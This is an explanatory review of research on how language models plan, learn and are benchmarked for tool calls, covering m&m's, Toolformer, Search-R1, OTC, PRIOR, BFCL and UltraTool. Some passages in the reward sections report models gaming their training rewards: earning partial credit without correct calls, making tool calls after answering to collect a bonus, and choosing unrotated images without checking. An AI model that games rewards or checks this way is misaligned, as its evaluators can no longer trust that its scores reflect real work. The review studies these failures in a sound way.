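The test's rules somewhat favored code. Each attempt ended after ten turns, and in each turn the model could make one JSON call or write one whole program. Current APIs let a model request several calls in one response, which would narrow that advantage.

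### All at once against step by step

Unlike the experiments above, *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, March 2024) directly compared plan-first with step-by-step planning on a range of models. Its benchmark has 33 tools, including image classifiers, speech recognition, photo editing and Wikipedia search. In a typical task, a user wants to learn about a garment in a photo, so the model has to classify the image as a kimono and then look up the word. The main test used 882 tasks, of which 653 needed three tools, 159 needed two and 70 needed one.

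Ten models wrote plans both all at once and step by step. The step-by-step prompt followed ReAct, in which a model writes a thought and one tool call at each step. The main score, tool-F1, is higher when a model names the tools the task needs and lower when it misses some or adds others. Every model scored higher when it planned all at once. The largest gap was 21.8 points, for GPT-3.5, and the gaps were smaller for stronger models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Planning all at once also used fewer input tokens. For GPT-4, it took about 2,200 per task, compared with 8,900 for planning step by step.

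Ma and colleagues found a reason in the transcripts, where models working step by step tended to stop as soon as the harness reported a successful call, whether or not they had finished what the user asked for. GPT-4's results fit this explanation. When it worked step by step, it named the right plan more often on one-tool tasks (84 percent against 79) but less often on three-tool tasks (57 percent against 67).

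A step-by-step model gives up an overview of the task in return for seeing results, so the comparison would be unfair if it saw none. In the basic setting, the harness reported only whether the model's output had the right format. In another setting, it ran the tools and returned their output or error messages. The share of plans with exactly the right tools in the right order was:

| Model | Step by step, format check | All at once, format check | Step by step, tools run | All at once, tools run |
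|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.4% | 45.8% | 14.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.3% | 59.6% | 18.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 24.8% | 41.8% | 30.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.7% | 70.6% | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Running the tools helped two of the step-by-step models slightly, but GPT-4's step-by-step score fell by ten points, and the gap between that score and its score when planning all at once doubled. Nearly all of the loss was on three-tool tasks, as would be expected if each success message could prompt the model to stop early. A lack of feedback therefore doesn't explain why step-by-step planning did worse.

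The feedback was not very useful, though. For example, a message that image classification worked doesn't help a model see that it should search Wikipedia next. More importantly, a tool's result could change almost nothing about the right plan, because Ma and colleagues fixed that plan before any tool ran. They drew each chain of tools from a graph of valid connections, then had GPT-4 write a request to match. They acknowledge that the benchmark has no tasks whose plan depends on an earlier result, which are the tasks step-by-step planning is meant for.

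They also checked final results on smaller samples. On 85 tasks judged by people, GPT-4 got 70 percent right planning all at once and 49 percent step by step. In an automatic check on 210 tasks, it scored 60.5 planning all at once and 50.9 step by step, although Gemini Pro and the smallest Llama model did slightly better step by step. For neither check do they give a separate figure for step-by-step planning with the tools' real output, which should suit that method best.

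The benchmark's results also differ from CodeAct's. Models chose tools about equally well in JSON and in Python, but many more of their Python plans crashed, often because the code failed to unpack a tool's output correctly. The two results are compatible because the benchmark's fixed chains of at most three calls don't need loops, so using code adds ways to fail and has little benefit.

### When each method should win

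The better way to plan depends largely on whether the result of one call changes what the next call should be. In the kimono task, the result changes only an argument of the next call, so the plan can use a placeholder, and having a complete plan keeps the model from stopping halfway. When a program crashes for an unknown reason, the first error message may determine what to look at next, so a plan written in advance is mostly guesswork. Choosing one step at a time should work better in that case, even though it uses more tokens.

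Search is worthwhile when there are several plausible routes, failures are easy to recognize, and calls made on abandoned routes do no harm. Writing a program works well when many calls follow the same pattern, such as one expense lookup for each member of a team, although a mistake in the program then affects every item. Anthropic suggests letting code call tools whose operations can run in parallel or are safe to repeat.

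### Newer models

Reasoning models alternate between reasoning and tool calls, much as ReAct did, but they do so without worked examples in the prompt. The criticism that ReAct relies on examples resembling the task therefore doesn't directly apply to them. They can also write a plan in their private reasoning and revise it after any result, so planning first and going step by step are less distinct than they were in 2024.

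Plan-first methods would probably gain less today than their lead in *m&m's* suggests. The lead was already much smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and part of it arose because models planning step by step stopped after their first successful call. o4-mini did not stop early in its eighteen-call trajectory about Olympic cities. Plan-first methods still use fewer tokens, because that advantage follows from how the step-by-step loop works.

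Reasoning models can also abandon a poor search and try another without a harness to manage branches. But the failed calls then stay in the context, and Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in the context can lead to new ones. ToolLLM's tree avoids some of this problem by returning to an earlier point, so it may still have some advantage over simple retrying.

The most recent evidence supports having the model write programs, but all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the feature. In Anthropic's "programmatic tool calling", the model writes Python that runs in an isolated container. When the code calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's software supplies the result. The result goes to the program, and the model receives only what the program prints. In Anthropic's version of the budget task, the program processes 50 to 100 expenses for each of twenty team members, and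 the model receives only the names and totals of the two or three who overspent.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. Accuracy gains were larger in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), where the model wrote code to discard irrelevant parts of web pages before reading them. On BrowseComp, a test of finding deliberately obscure facts online, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 33.3 to 46.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3 to 61.6 percent. Across this and a second search benchmark, the models used 24 percent fewer input tokens on average. But the price-weighted token total rose for Opus 4.6, which can happen when a model has to write a lot of filtering code.

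These comparisons are fair in that they use the same model with and without code, but they measure more than the effect of changing how the model orders its calls. Code also keeps irrelevant text out of the context, and for web search that may well be the larger benefit. The drawback is that code can hide information the model needs. If one of Ana's expenses has a note saying the airline refunded it, the program above still adds the expense to the total, and the model never sees the note.

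Code loses its advantage when the calls don't share a pattern. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current developer guide, gives results for τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which the model makes one or two calls in sequence each turn. Code left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8 percent. On a project management benchmark with 75 tools, it reduced billed input tokens by about 38 percent, again with no change in accuracy. These results agree with those from 2024, which together showed that code helped little with single calls and short chains but a lot with tasks that needed many calls. With current models, though, code sometimes reduces cost without improving accuracy.

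Harness settings also affect comparisons between models. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) lists programmatic tool calling among the harness features needed to match Anthropic's published search scores. According to Li, settings that make no difference in a short conversation start to matter once an agent makes more than 30 calls. An outside tester who leaves these features off can get a lower score from the same model.

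## Training experiments that teach models when and how to call tools

The planning experiments mostly changed the prompt or the harness. Training changes the model itself, so it can call a tool without worked examples in the prompt. The hard part is choosing which calls the model should learn from, because nobody has a list of when a tool would help a given model.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, let the model's own predictions decide. Their model, GPT-J, had 6.7 billion parameters and simply continued text. They gave it a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system, and built the training data in four steps:

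1. They showed GPT-J a few examples of calls to one tool, then had it insert candidate calls into ordinary text.
2. They ran every candidate.
3. They kept a call only if its result made the next few words easier to predict.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls in place.

One of the trained model's sentences contains this:

```
400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test
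```

The filter in step 3 is an inequality:

```
L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ = loss on the next words, given the call and its result
L⁻ = the smaller of two losses: with no call at all,
     and with the call but without its result
```

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. Only the next five tokens count, and the nearest count most. Suppose the loss is 2.1 with no call, 1.9 with the call alone and 0.4 with the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the first two, 1.9, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 1.5, so the call is kept if the threshold τ is 1 but not if it is 2. The comparison includes the call alone because the wording of a query can reveal the answer even if the tool adds nothing.

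This filter roughly measures how useful a call is to one particular model. If GPT-J could already predict "29%", the calculator would barely lower the loss and the filter would drop the call. At a threshold of 1, 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches passed the filter, but only 994 with calculator calls did.

On three sets of sentences with a missing fact at the end, the trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It called the question-answering tool on 98.1 percent of these sentences, but this rate is weak evidence of its judgment because Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. They also allowed only one call per input. The method could not teach chains of calls, because GPT-J wrote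 each candidate call without seeing the result of any other.

### Imitating synthetic trajectories

By 2024, developers wanted chat models that could take a request and a list of unfamiliar tools and write the right call. They usually had a strong model generate requests and calls, then trained a smaller model to imitate them. ToolLLM generated its trajectories by searching over real web APIs. The APIGen pipeline produced the xLAM dataset's 60,000 single-turn examples, and ToolACE drew on a pool of 26,507 tools and included some longer conversations.

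Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* that model-generated training data for tool use often contains calls without the reasoning that leads to them, and that the generating models make mistakes. They removed examples that were badly formatted or called tools missing from the list of available tools, which reduced a set of 10,500 single-turn ToolACE examples to 8,183.

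Imitation training also compares the model's output with the example token by token. It therefore treats a call as wrong if the arguments are the same but in a different order, even though the tool would do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained this way memorize trajectories instead of learning how to reason about a call. That would hurt most with tools the model did not see in training.

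In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate successful runs of simulated customer service in a shop, then tested it in other businesses with different tools and rules. Its success rate rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent in the shop but fell from 32.5 to 13.5 percent at an airline. It also rose in telecom (25.0 to 31.2 percent) and telehealth (22.5 to 30.0 percent), although those tests have only 18 and 20 tasks. The larger Qwen3-8B's success rate on the airline tasks hardly changed. So training a model to imitate work with one set of tools can help or hurt its performance with another, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

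Training a model to imitate examples can make it worse at ordinary tool calls. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports four small models' scores on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls, before and after they were trained to imitate 4,000 synthetic examples. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.5 to 47.1 percent, while Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 30.7 to 47.1 percent. The four models started between about 31 and 62 percent and all finished between 44 and 51, so the training seems to have moved strong and weak models towards a similar level.

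Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a smaller set of 400 examples taught it to call a tool almost regardless of the request. On requests that none of the available tools fitted, its accuracy fell from 62.7 percent before training to 8.1 percent after. Training on all 4,000 examples instead raised it to 72.3 percent.

### A reward worked through

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts, but no examples of good trajectories. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and may use a calculator. In simplified form, the reward is 1 if the final expression uses every number once and hits the target, and 0 otherwise.

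Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, the target is 22, and the model makes four attempts. The last column uses the formula from Lin and Xu's training.

| Attempt | Calculator call | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 5 + 7, returns 22 | 3 × 5 + 7 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 × 7 + 5, returns 26 | 3 × 7 + 5 | 0 | −1 |
| C | none | 3 × 5 + 7 | 1 | +1 |
| D | none | 5 × 7 − 3 | 0 | −1 |

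Attempts succeed half the time whether or not the model calls the calculator. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write the right expression, but no more or less likely to call the calculator.

Now suppose the model sees the 26 in attempt B, tries again and finds 22. Three attempts then get an advantage of +0.58 and attempt D gets −1.73. Both attempts that used the calculator become more likely. Of the two that didn't, one also gets +0.58, but D's −1.73 outweighs it. The model therefore learns to call the calculator, even though the call itself earns no reward.

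Xu and Wang first taught a model the call format by having it imitate examples in which a calculator call corrected an arithmetic error. They then trained it with reinforcement learning and tested it on 1,024 new puzzles. The share it solved in one attempt rose from 35.8 to 66.0 percent. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the share it solved at least once rose only from 73.7 to 76.6 percent. The training mostly made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

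The formula explains this. If the attempts at a puzzle all fail or all succeed, their scores are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. In Xu and Wang's best run, 60.7 percent of the groups of attempts had all failed or all succeeded, and the software discarded them. A variant that kept them became unstable after about 30 training steps.

### Rewarding the right call

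A reward can judge the call itself instead of the final answer. In Tool-N1, Zhang and colleagues scored one step at a time:

```
reward = 1  if the model reasons first and calls in the required format,
            and the tool's name and every argument match the reference call
         0  otherwise
```

Zhang and colleagues reused the xLAM and ToolACE examples but no longer required the model to imitate them word for word, so it had to find its own reasoning. The software compares names and values, regardless of the order of the arguments.

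The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.8 percent on the single-turn parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls, and GPT-4o scored 84.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues give two scores for the untrained model, 77.0 and 67.5 percent, so it is unclear how much the training raised the score.

They also compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same 5,518 examples. Imitating calls without reasoning gave 81.5 percent, imitating calls with reasoning gave 82.7, and reinforcement learning alone gave 83.2. Splitting the examples evenly between imitation and reinforcement learning also gave 83.2. Reinforcement learning therefore beat imitation with reasoning by half a point, a small gain for the extra compute it requires.

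Removing the requirement to reason in a set format before calling a tool lowered the main model's score from 84.8 to 81.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried partial credit, giving 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.2 for naming the right tool, even if the arguments were wrong. This lowered the score from 84.8 to 82.6 percent. They suspect that the model learned to earn the partial credit without learning to get the whole call right.

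Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that adds up points for the correct tool name, argument names and argument values. They also tried a gated version that gives points for arguments only if the tool is right, and for argument values only if the argument names are right.

| Reward | Zhang and colleagues, BFCL single-turn | Liu and colleagues, API-Bank | Liu and colleagues, BFCL V3 |
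|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 84.8% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Partial credit, added up | 82.6% | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| Partial credit, gated | not tested | 66.7% | 59.6% |

On API-Bank, the all-or-nothing reward even left Qwen2.5-7B slightly below its untrained score of 62.5 percent. The amount of data may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had nearly 70,000 examples and Liu and colleagues had 4,000, with four attempts at each. Under all-or-nothing scoring, all four attempts often get the same score, and the model then learns nothing from that example. Partial credit breaks these ties, which should matter more when examples are scarce. The tests also differ, since BFCL V3 includes conversations with several turns, which Zhang and colleagues left out.

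A larger limitation of both studies is that they need a reference call for every step, so a different call that would have worked just as well scores badly. The Tool-N1 reward also requires a call, so it teaches the model which tool to use and how, but not when to use none. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) has a separate reward for cases where no call is needed, which is 1 if the model makes none and 0 if it makes any.

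### Rewarding the right answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, ignored the calls and rewarded only a final answer that exactly matched the correct one. Their prompt told the model that it could search as often as it liked. The harness ran each query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserted three passages into the text. Training on two sets of questions gave these averages for Qwen2.5-7B across seven:

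| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Imitation of training examples | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One fixed search before answering | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

The model learned to search without seeing any examples of good searches. During the first 100 training steps, its responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because it searched more often and the responses included the retrieved passages.

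The trajectory contains text the model wrote and passages the search engine returned, and ordinary training would adjust the model towards producing both. Jin and colleagues excluded the returned passages from the update. When they included these passages, the average fell from 43.1 to 34.3 percent.

Rewarding the final answer doesn't require reference tool calls, so it works when there are many good ways to search. But the whole trajectory gets a single score, so training can reward useless searches and, as Ma, Yang and colleagues point out, penalize a correct call because the model later got the answer wrong.

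### Charging for each call

Search-R1's reward does not penalize searches, so training does not discourage a second search that might help. *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for tool calls to the reward. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), one version of this method compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest calls. If three correct attempts made one, two and five calls, the standard is one call.

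Across several tests, *OTC* reports up to 73.1 percent fewer calls and up to 229.4 percent higher "tool productivity" (roughly, correct answers per call) at comparable accuracy. The paper's later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, adds a second argument for penalizing tool calls. A model that can always call a tool may stop doing reasoning it is capable of, which the paper calls "cognitive offloading".

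Other teams have had mixed results with the same idea. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term when training a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy on mathematics, in one case by 14.2 percent. That comparison is weak because OTC could make up to three calls per problem and the rival method only one.

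The penalty has several known problems:

- The standard moves with the model. If no correct attempt in a group makes fewer than four calls, then four becomes the standard, however wasteful it is.
- *CARE-PO* notes that an efficiency reward can make the scores within a group equal, which leaves nothing to learn from.
- *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has found out what they are good for.

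*Synthesize and Reward* penalizes only the tool calls that exceed the number in a reference solution plus some slack, so the model can make more calls on hard tasks. Another part of the reward is for making the calls in the reference solution, and without the penalty the model could maximize that part by calling every tool. But setting the limit again requires someone to know how many calls a task should take.

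### How rewards misfire

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, show two ways a model can learn the wrong habit from a reasonable reward. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, tools to zoom in, rotate or flip an image, and draw lines or points on it. The tasks included reading sideways documents and finding small details in large photos.

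When training rewarded only correct answers, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. Sometimes it zoomed in once, but this made no real difference to its answer. Adding a bonus for tool use, as an earlier system had done, made the model call tools more often, but it frequently wrote its answer before calling them. These late calls could not improve the answer but still earned the bonus.

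Dong and colleagues describe these habits from individual cases and do not count them. Their scores show how much each reward achieved:

| Reward | Rotated documents | Small details | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 | 28.4 | 66.2 |
| Correct answers only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Correct answers plus a bonus for tool use | 71.1 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Correct answers and correct tool use, together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
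| Correct tool use first, then correct answers | 77.3 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

The bonus raised the score on rotated documents by 8.5 points, presumably because some of the extra calls came early enough to turn the page upright. But it lowered several other scores, including one for comparing objects in a photo, which fell from 89.5 to 80.3. On tables, where zooming and rotating rarely matter, guessing from the original image worked as well as any other approach.

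The paper's own solution, in the last row, splits training into two stages. In the first, the reward depends on what each tool call achieved, for example whether the zoom covered the right object or the rotation turned the page upright. In the second, the reward depends only on the answer, and the model may use tools or not. Combining both rewards in a single stage didn't work, because the model again tended to fall back on reasoning in text.

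Even the first stage had a loophole when some training images were already upright, because the model learned to pick the original as correct without checking. Using only rotated and flipped images raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of calls from 7.0 to 4.3. The method also depends on knowing the right tool use in advance, which is easy for a page the researchers rotated themselves but much harder for an open-ended web search.

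Rewarding only the tool calls and the answer can have other side effects, and some experiments have found more tool hallucination after such training.

### Reasoning before the call

A model trained on correct answers can stop using its tools. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the imitation stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning.

One experiment gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a zoom tool and a Python tool, then trained it separately on three sets of 2,000 example trajectories. The tool-using examples had one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. Each set also had the same 500 examples without tools. The sets were about equal in total length, so examples with more calls had less room for reasoning before each call. Every version of the model then went through identical reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

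| | One call | Two or three calls | Four or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens before each call in the examples | 623 | 302 | 161 |
| Attempts that use a tool, after imitation | 68% | 59% | 51% |
| Attempts that use a tool, after reinforcement learning | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| Effect of tool access on accuracy, after imitation | −0.3 points | −14.7 points | −20.1 points |
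| Effect of tool access on accuracy, after reinforcement learning | 0.0 points | −2.9 points | −2.7 points |

The model trained on the most tool calls almost stopped making them, and the fifth row suggests why. After imitation training, that model did 20 points worse with tools than without them, so reinforcement learning would have discouraged their use.

Hu and colleagues put this into a formula. For a given question, let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of attempts without a tool. In an idealized version of training, I changes at this rate:

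```
dI/dt = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)
```

Tool use grows if C is greater than D and shrinks if C is smaller. In the first version of the Countdown example, C and D were both one half, so training didn't push the model either way. The formula also fits the guessing that Dong and colleagues saw. If a model zooms clumsily at first, guessing scores better, and the model can stop zooming before it has learned to do it well. That may be why teaching the tools first helped.

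It is less certain that the amount of reasoning was the cause, because the number of calls and the reasoning before each call changed together. To test this, Hu and colleagues took the set with four or more calls, kept the 320 examples with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to match the original amount of training. After the same reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66.2 to 69.8 percent. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.4 percent, so reasoning per call explains at most part of the gain. Choosing examples by total reasoning gave only 65.2 percent, perhaps because many poorly explained calls can add up to a high total.

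Another test kept the questions, calls and results of 720 examples but deleted about half of the reasoning before each call. Accuracy fell from 67.9 to 65.9 percent. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself matters, although the difference is only two points.

After training on the selected examples, access to tools raised the model's accuracy by 1.2 points, where before it had lowered it by 2.7. The model did not consistently use tools more often. Its tool use rose on two sets of mathematics problems but fell from 2.2 to 0.6 percent of attempts on a set of questions about charts. As graded by a judge model, GPT-6.1-Sol, the largest improvement was in how the model used the results of its calls. On one of the mathematics sets, the share of successful Python results that it used correctly rose from 42 to 71 percent.

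More reasoning before each call was associated with tool use that persisted through reinforcement learning, but only across the three original sets. Persistent use doesn't mean the tools were useful, since the version that still used tools in 75 percent of its attempts scored the same when Hu and colleagues removed them.

### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used short tasks, a handful of tools and open models with at most 14 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the rewards or tasks it used to train o3 and o4-mini, or how much of the training was imitation.

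Some of the lessons should carry over to larger models because they depend on the scoring rather than the model. When every attempt in a group gets the same score, a method that compares scores with the group average gets no training signal from them, whatever the model's size. A bonus for any call also rewards useless calls, and a larger model may well be better at finding such loopholes.

Effect sizes carry over between models much less well, and sometimes the direction changes. Search-R1 improved on a fixed search by about 13 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 5 with a 3-billion one. Zhang and colleagues saw little gain from their training at 1.5 billion parameters or below, and their Qwen models did better than Llama models of the same size. Imitating the same 4,000 examples helped Qwen2.5-1.5B and hurt Qwen2.5-7B. Because results can reverse between two models of the same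 family, they are a poor basis for predicting how a far larger model will respond.

Frontier models also begin training with different tool-use ability. This matters because the formula in *PRIOR* depends on whether attempts with tools already do better than attempts without them. A model that starts out competent with tools might keep using them under a plain reward for correct answers, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave them up. However, attempts in *PRIOR* were limited to eight calls. Frontier agents often make many more, which makes it even harder to tell from a single final score which calls were worth making.

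## Tests of picking the right tool and filling in its arguments

Many tests score a single tool call, because the final score of a long trajectory gives little information about any one call in it. The model receives a request and some tool schemas and writes a call, which software compares with a known answer. The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which several of the training experiments used.

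### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces an item with a question about a dice game and a function named `calc_binomial_probability`. Suppose the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a loaded die that lands on six 60 percent of the time. The right call is:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL mostly scores a call by its structure. The software parses the call into a tree of its parts, called an abstract syntax tree, and checks the function's name and each argument against the accepted answers. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows for differences in argument order and formatting but is strict about types. A call that puts `p` first therefore passes, but `p="0.6"` fails because the value is text, and `p=60` fails because it is the wrong number. Patil,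 Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method scales easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to run them.

For some items, the software runs the call and checks the result, as *LoopTool* (2025) describes. A call can pass this check but fail a comparison with the expected arguments. For example, five sixes in 20 rolls means 15 rolls that are not sixes, so a call with `k=15` and `p=0.4` returns the same probability as the expected call, about 0.0013.

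BFCL also includes items where the model should not call any tool because none of those listed fits, though one often looks relevant. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model called `lawsuit_search` when given the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". Three models, each trained on a different dataset, made needless calls on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 such items.

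Training can make this problem worse, as with Qwen2.5-7B. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning raised a small model's score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations from 21.9 to 26.6 percent but lowered its accuracy on V1's items with no suitable tool from 88.8 to 75.0 percent.

### Four versions and their scores

The project page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions. Gorilla is the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard.

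| Version | Released | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Early 2024 | Single-turn items written by experts, with one or several tools and one or several calls |
| V2 | August 2024 | Single-turn items contributed by companies and open-source users, which BFCL calls "live" |
| V3 | September 2024 | Conversations with several turns and steps |
| V4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory, and sensitivity to the format of the prompt |

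V3 uses a new scoring method because its conversations can change files or bookings in a simulated system. After each turn, the software compares the system's state with the state the reference calls produce.

In March 2024, Willison noted that Berkeley's own Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten. Open models have since improved a lot for their size. LLM Stats' *BFCL v2* lists Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, at 77.3 percent. In *TOUMAII* (2026), Granite 4.1 3B, with less than a twentieth as many parameters, scores 76.5 percent on the live items. The comparison is rough because the two scores may not combine the same categories.

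An overall V4 score is a poor guide to how well a model makes single calls. Granite gets 87.0 percent on V1's items but only 37.8 percent on V4 overall. V1's items, live items and items with no suitable tool each count for 10 percent of the V4 score, multi-turn conversations for 30 percent, and web search and memory tasks for 40 percent. Granite scores 23.0 percent on the conversations. Its overall score also includes a web search score of 1 percent, which *TOUMAII* sets aside because those items need an outside service.

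*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) lists scores for several larger models on the live items that need one call:

| Model | One tool offered | Several tools offered |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.4% | 48.2% |

Differences in format, more than differences in ability, probably explain why Opus 4.5 scores 30 points below the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at choosing between tools, and why GPT-5.2 scores below GPT-4.1. On live items that need several calls to one tool, o4-mini scores zero, while GPT-4.1 scores 68.8 percent. In its trajectory about Olympic cities, o4-mini made its calls one after another, and a scorer that requires them all in one response would fail every such attempt.

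The software between the model and the test can matter even more. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, cite an experiment in which changing only this software raised one model's score on BFCL V4 from 0.00 to 0.96. The format of the call makes little difference on average. Across 14 models, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found 78.6 percent accuracy when models made the calls in JSON and 77.0 percent when they wrote code to make them.

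### Three different errors

A failed call can have several causes. UltraTool, which Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, released in January 2024, tests three of them separately:

- **Not seeing that a step needs a tool.** The model gets a correct plan and marks which steps require one.
- **Choosing the wrong tool.** The model gets the plan and eight tools, including distractors, and picks one for each step that needs it.
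- **Giving wrong arguments.** The model gets the plan and the right tools, and fills in the arguments.

Because the model always starts from a correct plan, an error in one test can't cause an error in the next. These are some of the scores on the English version, which has 1,000 samples per test:

| Model | Need for a tool, per step | Need for a tool, whole plan | Choice of tool, per step | Choice of tool, whole plan | Arguments |
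|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.9 | 62.5 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 87.6 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 60.5 |

Llama 2 70B usually detected that a step needed a tool but often picked the wrong one, while GPT-3.5 was better at picking a tool than at detecting where one was needed. An overall score would not show these different weaknesses, which would need different training to fix.

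GPT-4 judged the need for a tool correctly on 90.9 percent of steps but got every step right in 62.5 percent of plans. This is close to the 62 percent expected if a plan had five independent steps, each with a 90.9 percent chance of being right.

The argument scores measure how similar the model's text is to the reference, not the share of arguments that are correct. They use similarity because the same value can be written in several ways. If a model books a flight for 2024-03-06 instead of 2024-03-05, nine of the ten characters match, so the date scores 90 percent even though the flight is on the wrong day. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the first version of the reference plans and calls, which experts then corrected.

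The newer benchmark *PluginEval* (2026) is stricter, counting a request as a success only if the model calls every required tool with every argument right. It divides failures into missed tools and wrong arguments, and wrong arguments into errors about time, missing arguments and incorrect values. It also counts calls to tools that the request does not require.

### Finding a tool among thousands

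UltraTool offers eight tools per choice, but a large company or public marketplace can have more than ten thousand. That many schemas don't fit in the context, so a program called a retriever first scores every tool description against the request and returns the best matches. The model then reads only the schemas of those tools and picks one.

Some retrievers count the words that the request shares with each tool's description, giving rare words more weight. BM25, a standard method of this kind, needs no training. Other retrievers turn the request and each description into vectors and compare them. These can match "hotel" with "lodging" but may require training on the particular collection of tools.

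Retrievers work poorly on requests that have several parts. If a user wants a flight to New York and a hotel there, words from one part interfere with the search for the other. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model split the request into steps first. BM25 then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

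The team, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained three small Qwen3 models in this study, published in October 2026. The models first imitated examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, and then went through reinforcement learning. For choosing a tool, the reward was 1 for the right tool and 0 otherwise. For splitting the request, the reward depended on what BM25 found:

```
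precision = steps that found a needed tool / all steps
recall    = sum of (1 / rank of each tool found) / number of needed tools
reward    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the model splits the travel request into three steps. The first finds the flight tool at rank 1, the second finds the hotel tool at rank 4, and the third finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the reward is about 0.65. The model can get a higher reward by dropping the third step and wording the hotel search more like the tool's description.

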